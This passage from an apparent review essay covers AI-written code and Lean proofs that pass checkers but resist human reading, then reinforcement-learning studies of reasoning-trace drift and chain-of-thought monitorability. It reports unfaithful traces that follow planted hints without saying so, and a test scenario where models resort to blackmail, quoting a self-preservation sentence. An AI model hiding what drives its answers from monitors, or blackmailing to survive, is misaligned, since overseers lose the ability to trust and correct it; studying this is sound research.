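Mankowitz and colleagues named this saving the "AlphaDev swap move" and explained that it works because `b` and `c` are already in order. The largest saving in the table is also simple to explain. The human version has a separate routine for each number of items, while AlphaDev's version sorts the first three and then inserts the fourth, if there is one, where it belongs.

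One published fragment of AlphaDev's sorting code is correct only under an assumption that does not appear in its instructions. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) describes running the fragment on the numbers 3, 1, 2 and getting 2, 1, 3, which looked like a mistake. The explanation was in a comment in the standard C++ library, to which DeepMind had contributed the new routines. The fragment was only one step of a sorting routine and assumed that two of the numbers were already in order.

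Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines into C++ before adding them to the library. For five numbers, they used a version with 43 instructions because it led to more efficient C++ than the one with 42. Sorting sequences of five became up to 70% faster, and sorting more than 250,000 items about 1.7% faster. Justine then rewrote the routines in plain C and made the crucial step a function called `PartialSort3`. Compiled for an ARM processor, the routine for five numbers uses 11 registers, which Justine considers too many to keep in mind at once. A reader can check the C version piece by piece because its steps are named.

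Clear code was also sometimes faster. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents a straightforward C function for sorting three numbers. It compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's version, but AlphaDev's took 6% longer with one compiler and 24% longer with another. Justine found that a general sorting program handled 255 megabytes per second with AlphaDev's routines and 275 without them.

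Neri also challenged a claim by Mankowitz and colleagues that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Neri wrote one with 14 instructions, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which has no jumps. Mankowitz and colleagues had based their claim on an exhaustive search through about $10^{32}$ programs, but they had limited AlphaDev to certain instructions, and the search presumably had similar limits.

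The version with 15 instructions is harder to follow than AlphaDev's, although a person wrote it. It compares the numbers in pairs, packs the three outcomes into one number using the carry flag, and looks up each number's final position in a table. It also contains a mistake that is easy to miss. The carry flag gives the result of an unsigned comparison, so -1 counts as the largest possible value, and the routine sorts -1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, -1. The comments describe an ordinary comparison. A person who tries only to make code short can produce code as obscure as a search does, and can miss errors in it as a result.

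Newer systems often search through source code instead of machine instructions. In AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions return to the model as examples. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also produced a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The developers chose this rule over a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. The tests did not reward readability, so the rule was probably readable because the language model writes code much as people do.

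## AI-written code and proofs that pass the checker

Code written by a language model usually has ordinary names and comments, but it can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to the maintainers, the people who run the project. A maintainer reviews a proposed change, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge it into the project. Maintainers check whether the change works and whether colleagues will be able to follow and modify it later.

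### Passing the tests and passing review

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests, which the developers of the human solutions had written. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's researchers then read 15 of the changes, one per task, and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

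| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor quality, such as verbose or hard-to-read code | 64% | 50% |

The tests caught most of the changes that did not work, but changes that passed had nearly as many of the other problems. This is weak evidence because only four changes passed, so 50% means two changes. Many of the problems were omissions, such as missing documentation, rather than obscure code. METR's researchers guessed that a passing change would need another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours.

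One of the tasks was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version contains these lines:

```
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
    return '';
}
```

The length of a list is never negative, so `count` is always at least 1 and the program never reaches the `return`. A test that only compares outputs can't detect this small piece of padding, but a reader has to stop and work out that the check is pointless.

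In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 changes to those projects written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores a model by running tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so reviewers clearly differ in what they accept. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this correction, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automatic tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

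Readability accounts for only part of that gap, because the maintainers also rejected changes that did not fix the problem or that broke other code. "Code quality", the category closest to readability, includes verbosity and departures from a project's standards. The test score was a poor guide to code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same number of passing changes, 61 and 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

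METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR also expects better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

More recent models have done better on a benchmark that includes code quality in the score. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write tasks and specify what a change must do before they would merge it. (Their employer, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin.) A change scores zero if it fails any of the requirements classed as blockers. If it passes them all, smaller items, which usually include readability and style, raise or lower its score.

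In one of the tasks, the model has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. The maintainer wanted a warning of several lines to go through the helper as a whole:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
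```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because the helper currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. If a programmer later changed the helper to write warnings to a file, the second version would send the first line to the file but still print the second on the screen. The maintainer treated this as a blocker, even though the two versions would give the same result in any test of their present behaviour.

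Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Since a change that fails a blocker scores zero, Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models with improved coding, so the top score may have risen. The benchmark mixes readability with correctness, and its new criteria mainly concern thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug. An AI judge also applies the maintainers' criteria for code quality, so a high score is only indirect evidence that people find the code easy to follow.

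These studies compare different finished models rather than the same model before and after training on unit-test rewards, so they don't show whether such training makes code harder to read. In its 2025 report, METR raised the possibility that rewarding only what tests can measure widens the gap, but did not test it.

### What Lean checks and what it ignores

Tests try only some of a program's possible inputs. A proof checker is much stricter, because a proof has to cover every case. The checker that mathematicians use most is Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as a programming language and proof assistant for precise definitions, statements and proofs. It comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have already formalised, meaning written out in Lean. Here is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

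```
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm   -- write m as a + a
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn   -- write n as b + b
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines, up to `:=`, state the theorem, and the rest proves it. The last line gives `a + b` as half of `m + n` and leaves the arithmetic to an automatic routine called `omega`. Lean expands this into a fully detailed proof and passes it to the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as a small trusted component that has to check every proof.

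The kernel would still accept the proof if someone changed `a` and `b` to `x17` and `x18`, deleted the comments and inserted an irrelevant proof that 2 + 2 = 4. It would also accept a version that took a thousand lines to reach the same conclusion. Names, order and length affect the result only if they make the proof invalid or too large for the computer to check.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an article on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a short definition named after Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that when $n$ is 3 or more, no natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$. This looks like the theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, though it would reject any attempt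 to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the easier theorem may have a valid proof.

Once a proof passes the checker, a person can trust it without reading it, but someone still has to read the statement it proves. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, this means reading about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. The article's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. According to the article, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the AI system managed to prove it.

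The gap between paper and code also matters for the 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code that Xena counts, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For instance, one paper proves Lech's conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result.

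Lean's developers have made proof checking more reliable. After AI models found bugs in the kernel in 2026, Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a second checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A faster and more reliable checker reduces the need to read a proof for errors, but it doesn't make the proof easier to learn from.

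### Why the proofs are hard to read

Mathematicians have complained about both the Lean code and the accompanying papers. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven experts on formal proof who are broadly optimistic about AI, calls most of the papers in OpenAI's October release "impenetrable". It also describes OpenAI's written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as mostly incomprehensible, although the Lean version left little doubt that the solution was correct.

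Unreadable code and proofs have several causes, which call for different remedies. One is that the checker doesn't assess style. Lean checks only the formal code, so a muddled explanation in the written paper doesn't affect whether a proof passes. Even code that passes can be hard to use. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a result on packing spheres in higher dimensions, the mathematicians already working on the project tried to clean up the code for the 8-dimensional case. They found it easier to discard it and start again, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues point out that nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal version was valuable only if people could build on it.

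Some proofs are too long for anyone to read, whatever their style. Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading that proof at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Some of this length may be unavoidable, because a formal proof has to spell out any background missing from Mathlib, even if a human paper would cite it in a sentence.

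Unfamiliar ideas can also make even a short, tidy proof slow to read. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is both unfamiliar and poorly written. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even a good approximate solution is hard to find. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, texted her first impressions on the night of the release, and Aaronson (2026) published them in *The Mathocalypse*. Some of her complaints are about the writing. The paper names earlier results without explaining why they apply, and many of its citations are irrelevant. She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra for the basic properties of one construction, which it pieced together from claims all over the paper.

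Her other remarks concern the mathematics. The proof uses a new error-correcting code (a way of storing information with redundancy) with a complicated recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness", though she suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. Rewriting the proof could bring its scattered claims together, but the code would still be unfamiliar.

Experts can sometimes come to understand an unfamiliar proof if they have time to rewrite it. In early November, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials that take $n$ bits as input and always give a value between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has degree $d$ and its value varies enough, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it, however large $n$ is. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result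 rules out a large quantum speedup on most inputs for yes-or-no questions.

Four researchers at MIT and Stanford worked to understand the proof, with help from Anthropic's public models. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), organises it into four main steps and explains how each relates to earlier work. To bring out the key ideas, they did not try to get the best possible numbers, and their version gives a weaker bound on the influence than the original. A score based only on the strength of the theorem would rank their clearer version lower.

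The AI companies often publish before anyone has done this kind of work. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems. According to a Chinese business news report, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), they describe problem-solving as only a tool and a proxy for the main goal, conceptual understanding. They object that companies have announced some solutions too hastily to write them up properly, identify the new ideas or credit earlier work. Human results normally go through years of talks, discussion and simplification before they reach textbooks.

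Xena gives a possible example of such haste, its author's impression that OpenAI published its October papers while some of the Lean code was still incomplete. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the conjecture that additions and multiplications can't compute a quantity called the permanent efficiently, within a day of each other. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares how many operations each proof shows to be necessary for an $n \times n$ table of numbers: at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ in Anthropic's proof and $\exp(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n))$ in OpenAI's. Anthropic's bound is stronger, but the bounds don't show which proof is easier to follow.

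More time helps only if somebody understands the result well enough to explain it. *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) quotes the Korean mathematician Sang-il Oum, who sees a growing number of papers by people who used a language model to settle a small problem without understanding the mathematics. He finds many of these papers uncomfortable to read.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he notes that the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. A community of mathematicians may have to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The work on the Aaronson–Ambainis proof supports him. However, each part of a long human proof usually has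 an author who understood it and can answer questions, while readers of an AI proof may have to start without one.

### How far the causes can be separated

AI authorship alone doesn't make a proof unreadable. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians built on them. The companies announced these two results separately instead of among hundreds of other papers. Any extra care they took over separately announced results may not be enough to explain the difference, because OpenAI also announced its Navier–Stokes solution separately, and that text was still mostly incomprehensible.

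These examples come from experts who wrote about the proofs that impressed or annoyed them, sometimes within hours of a release. They are not a random sample, and nobody compared them with human proofs of the same theorems. METR's studies included human-written changes for comparison, but those had already been reviewed and revised, so they don't show how a person's first attempt would have fared.

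The companies have also disclosed little about what they reward in training. A model might write an obscure proof because its training rewarded it only for passing Lean's check, because the problem was hard, or because nobody asked it for a clear explanation. The difference in code quality between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 could come from the rewards, the training data or the instructions the models received. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to train copies of the same model with different rewards and compare the code and proofs those copies write.

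## Training experiments in which only the answer is rewarded

Researchers saw language drift under task rewards years before reasoning models existed. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two dialogue agents to divide books, hats and balls, which each agent valued differently. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiations and were then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for the value of the items they got. When both agents learned at once, their messages diverged from human English, so the team kept one agent fixed. In 2019, Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela found the same problem in translation. One agent translated French into English, another translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. The English drifted, but it stayed closer to normal usage when the researchers also rewarded likely English and tied the messages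 to pictures.

Those agents were trained on little human text. A modern language model starts out trained on far more, so it has a much stronger tendency to use words normally. But two agents can settle on a private code if training changes both the sender and the receiver. That condition still holds for a reasoning model, because the same network writes the trace and reads it back.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

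The best-known experiment of this kind trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. The developers skipped the usual first step of training on worked solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, and the reward depended only on correctness and format.

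The 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions each, produced about 5.3 million outputs. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor.

The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favor length. DeepSeek-AI counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", which suggest that the model is reconsidering a step, and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Longer traces alone would raise this count. The timing of "wait" is more telling, since the word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent only after step 8,000.

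The developers report poor readability, although a person can easily follow a trace in which the model writes "wait" and goes back over an equation. They suggest that the model mixes English and Chinese because its base model was trained mostly on data in those two languages. The poor readability and language mixing fit the prediction that wording drifts when nothing anchors it, since the KL penalty was tiny and its reference kept changing. But this is one run, with no comparison run that kept the reference fixed, and the developers described the poor readability but did not measure it.

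### A reward for staying in one language

For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first collected thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

$$\text{reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}.$$

A 300-word trace with 30 words in the wrong language gets 0.9, only 0.1 less than a trace with none. But when all 16 answers to a question are correct, this difference determines which traces training favours.

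The developers tested the language reward separately on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from the same readable examples. Language consistency fell gradually during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

This is stronger evidence than the account of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the two runs differ only in the reward. Without the language reward, the model's initially readable reasoning became less readable, though gradually, as predicted. The small loss in coding performance could mean that switching languages helps a little on such problems, or just that training for a second goal interferes with the first. A string of random English words would get full marks on the language measure, so the test shows that a reward can keep the model in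 one language, but not that its reasoning stays clear.

### Arithmetic that switches to English

Switching languages can also earn a model more reward. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes experiments in which three small models were trained on translated versions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in five languages and rewarded for correct answers. The researchers removed formulas from the reasoning traces and measured the share of words in each language's script.

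| Model | Language of the problems | Accuracy, before → after | Words in that language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Japanese | 7.2% → 52.6% | 86.2% → 2.3% |

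The traces ended up at least 80% English in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Each of those seven gained at least 17 points of accuracy, and none of the other eight gained that much. OLMo, whose training data was mostly English, switched to English in all five languages.

The researchers call this "cross-lingual collapse" and attribute it to the model occasionally continuing a Ukrainian problem in English. If the English attempts succeed more often, training makes English more probable, which produces more English attempts. Llama switched from Ukrainian to English between about steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy jumped at the same time.

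Two further results support this explanation. When the researchers restricted sampling to the likeliest tokens, which makes a sudden change of language rarer, Llama kept 82% of its words in Ukrainian, but its accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 70.9% without the restriction. Qwen used less Korean when it trained on harder problems. After 2,000 steps on arithmetic alone, it still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. With harder mathematics mixed in, that share was 14.5% after the same number of steps, and accuracy on a set of competition problems was 46.7% instead of 27.1%. Some of that gain must come from practice on harder problems rather than from the use of English.

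The outcome reward favoured English because English worked better, so the change wasn't drift between equally good wordings. In the runs that switched, the original language nearly vanished, and at least one switch was abrupt. This counts against the prediction that reasoning that starts out readable stays readable and that any change is gradual.

The traces became unreadable to someone who knows only Ukrainian, but readable to an English speaker. The models moved toward the language most common in their training data rather than toward a private code. A language-consistency reward kept Llama writing in Ukrainian but reduced the accuracy gain. That loss looks larger than in DeepSeek-AI's test, perhaps because a small model reasons so much better in English than in Ukrainian.

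### How many words change

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning often leaves most of a model's wording unchanged. Cai and colleagues generated solutions from trained models, always choosing the most likely token. For each token, they then checked whether the original model would have chosen the same one given the same preceding text. Models trained by reinforcement learning differed from the original model much less often than models trained to imitate written solutions.

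The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens. Under the original model, traces produced after reinforcement learning had about the same perplexity as the model's own traces, while those produced after imitation training had considerably higher perplexity.

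The tokens that did change were mostly ordinary words that begin a solution, such as "Alright", or change its direction, such as "But" and "Wait". One example problem asks for the area of a small triangle inside a larger one. The original model gives a short, tidy and wrong solution. The trained model first restates the problem and raises the possibility of a typo. It tries coordinates, reaches a contradiction, switches to vectors and gets the right answer, 8. The reader has to follow the failed attempt, but every sentence is in plain English.

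Some of these runs had a KL coefficient of 0.001 and others had no KL penalty, so a weak or absent penalty doesn't always lead to much drift. The results fit the prediction that a model that starts out writing readably will continue to do so. However, the researchers stopped their own runs once the average reward hadn't improved for five consecutive steps, and much longer training might have changed the writing more. A long trace can also contain a few strange phrases without much effect on its average perplexity, and perplexity doesn't indicate readability if the original model already wrote badly.

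### Monitorability rises early, then stalls

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that reasoning traces often become easier to monitor early in training, which is evidence against the idea that training on answers gradually ruins them. They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, for 800 steps on different kinds of problems. They rewarded correct answers, with a small addition for format.

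To measure monitorability, they added a misleading hint to each question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a wrong answer. Another language model, the monitor, then read the trace and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is roughly the share of influenced answers the monitor flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it doesn't flag. For example, a monitor with shares of 70% and 90% would score 0.63.

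| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain up to step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | -0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These are averages over both models, and individual cases could be worse. After training on science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model became clearly less monitorable on code. In a separate test with the smaller model, the average score was 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. The researchers suspect that the model solved the hard problems too rarely to develop a consistent way of reasoning.

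The score can rise without traces becoming easier to read. The monitor misses the professor's influence when a trace in perfect English never mentions the professor, while a garbled trace passes if it contains the words "the professor says B, so B". The monitor is also a language model, which may cope with mixed languages better than a person would. *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses another definition, based on whether a monitor can predict a key hidden variable from the reasoning. This also tests what a trace reveals rather than how easy it is to read.

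Xiong and colleagues point out that the score has a weakness even as a measure of monitorability, because it was higher in models whose answers attended more to the question and less to the trace. Such a model may mention the hint only because it repeats more of the question, which would give monitors false confidence. In a second test, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. The results were more reassuring, at least for the larger model, because they mostly agreed with the hint scores.

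### Rewarding shorter traces

The experiments so far put no price on length. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, added one that applies only to correct answers. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one of length $L$ gets

$$1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right),$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same question, and $\sigma$ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer of average length gets 0.80, one that is a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.71. However long it is, it never falls below 0.6, so a long correct answer always beats a short wrong one.

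After 100 training steps, a model with 7 billion parameters used about half as many tokens on school arithmetic with similar accuracy. On harder mathematics it used 30% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by about one point. On AIME problems it used 16% fewer, and its accuracy rose slightly. Because the penalty compares answers to the same question, it doesn't penalize the longer answers that hard problems require.

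A cruder length penalty can make a model less accurate. In an experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters received 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for every token, whether or not the answer was correct. In 50 steps, its average response on school arithmetic shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward on these problems would still have risen, from 0.539 - 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 - 0.147 = 0.209. The KL coefficient of 0.04, forty times DeepSeek-AI's, did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

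Some penalties remove much more text with little loss of accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) simply cut off answers that ran past a limit, which shortened outputs by more than 70% with better accuracy than earlier methods. They attribute the losses in other experiments to poor training rather than to crude penalties. According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters could still answer school arithmetic problems correctly with 90% less reasoning. Most of the original reasoning was therefore unnecessary on those problems, at least once the model had adapted to working without it.

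Most of these experiments tracked only accuracy and length, so they don't show whether the shorter traces became harder to read. Anwar and colleagues also measured coverage and legibility, and the combined score fell slightly. *InfoDensity* (2026) warns that rewards based on length alone can produce answers that look concise but leave out necessary reasoning.

Some measures of legibility can't detect this loss because they give shorter traces higher scores. One measure in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* is 1 divided by the number of tokens. By that measure, the traces of the 1-billion-parameter model above became 2.7 times as legible, while the model lost a third of its correct answers. The paper also includes a better test for missing steps, in which a weaker model has to continue a trace from the middle.

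The online post *side effects of length penalty in rl* applies Arora and Zanette's kind of reward to Qwen3-4B and to an 8-billion-parameter model from the Nemotron family. The post reports shortcuts but no degenerate text. Before training with the length penalty, Qwen3-4B counted the spelling mistakes in a long text with a single error by checking every word, and it was right 94% of the time. After training it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph. A reader could still follow such a trace easily, because the model had cut down the work rather than the wording.

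The post also disputes a finding by Arora and Zanette that a length penalty makes traces less faithful. Both teams planted hints and looked at how the model treated them, but Arora and Zanette searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Their method counts a trace as faithful even if the model writes that the professor prefers X but that it must think for itself, then picks X because of the hint. The post instead used a language model to judge whether the trace admitted relying on the hint. By this standard, faithfulness rose as traces got shorter, even in Arora and Zanette's own models. Under the strongest penalty, a preference for the kind of shorter answers Qwen3-4B already gave could account for only about 41% of the rise. The post's researchers don't know what caused the rest.

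This agrees with a result of Xiong and colleagues. When they raised the output limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the average monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. So compression does not always make reasoning harder to monitor, even if it removes steps that a human reader would like to see.

### Comparing the designs

The experiments vary so much in design that their disagreements are not surprising:

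| Experiment | Parameters | Length of training | Prediction it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | 10,400 steps | Drift grows without an anchor: fits, but no comparison run |
| Language-consistency test | 7 billion | Not comparable | A readable start persists: only partly, with a gradual decline |
| Translated arithmetic | 1 to 3 billion | Up to 2,000 steps | A readable start persists: fails where English works better |
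| Cai and colleagues | 4 to 32 billion | Mostly until the reward levelled off | A readable start persists: fits |
| Length rewards | 1 to 8 billion | 50 to 100 steps in three of the studies | Length costs produce compression: fits for length, little evidence on wording |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and some of Cai and colleagues' models had the same KL coefficient, 0.001, but they differ in size, training time and starting data. The experiment with the strongest KL penalty also had the crudest length penalty, so we can't tell from it whether a weaker KL penalty would have made compression worse.

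A model's starting data matters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began without examples of readable reasoning, while most of the smaller models had already learned from instructions or worked solutions. Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that it also matters whether the task is new to the model, as arithmetic in Japanese nearly was to OLMo.

Some evidence supports the prediction that graded answers stay readable while ungraded reasoning changes. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, not on the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1 often mixes nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into its reasoning before giving a coherent answer. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero does the same even though nobody graded its answers for clarity, so grading can't be the whole explanation.

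Direct ratings of readability are mixed. Research on prover-verifier games, in which a model has to convince a weaker checker, found that training for correct answers alone can make solutions less legible. In another experiment, however, one control run that rewarded only answers kept near-perfect readability scores. Short runs are weak evidence that traces will stay readable, because in DeepSeek-R1-Zero even a pattern as conspicuous as writing "wait" became common only after 8,000 steps, ten times the length of Xiong and colleagues' main runs.

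## Experiments on whether the unreadable text does any work

Strange text in a reasoning trace may be useful shorthand, or it may be vestigial, in which case removing it should not make the model less accurate. It is hard to tell which from its appearance. One commenter tries to do so in a discussion of the online essay *The unintelligibility is ours*, arguing that the odd words OpenAI's model o3 repeats are drift because repeating a word doesn't shorten the text.

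Experiments can test such guesses, but each design leaves room for a second explanation:

| What researchers do | If accuracy falls | If accuracy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or reword part of a trace | The words mattered, or the edited text was unfamiliar to the model | The words didn't matter, or the model restored their content later |
| Block a language while the model writes | Switching helped, or the block forced the model into awkward wording | The model could manage without switching |
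| Train a model on altered traces, or none | The original text helped, or the altered text was harder to learn from | A model can learn the task without that text |
| Give the trace to another model | The trace leaves out steps, or the second model can't follow its style | The trace adds little, or the second model didn't need help |

### Editing one sentence at a time

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) measured how much it matters that an edit is unfamiliar to the model. In a test scenario where reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail, the researchers inserted sentences into the traces that might discourage it, such as an expression of doubt. Some sentences were handwritten or came from other traces. For others, the researchers sampled many continuations from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

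The handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. About a quarter of the handwritten and borrowed sentences had no visible effect even on the text right after them, compared with 11% of the model's own. So an edit can fail because the model ignores text it would not have written, even when a sentence of its own with the same meaning would have changed its behavior.

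A model may repeat the content of a deleted sentence later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the content no longer reappeared. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the model's decision. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. *Thought Anchors* (2025) similarly uses resampling to estimate how strongly one sentence affects whether a particular later one appears.

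Simpler edits often can't separate a step's wording from its meaning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by deleting single steps, paraphrasing them or replacing them with filler. The three edits had highly correlated outcomes. Deletion and filler usually disturbed the model's later internal activity more than paraphrasing did, which suggests that meaning has some effect, but the differences were too diffuse to show the function of any particular step.

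A trace can also affect the answer even when a reader can't tell from it that the model was given a hint. Macar and colleagues gave a model questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and picked 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied increasingly long portions of each trace into a prompt that had no hint. The longer the portion, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

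### Blocking a language

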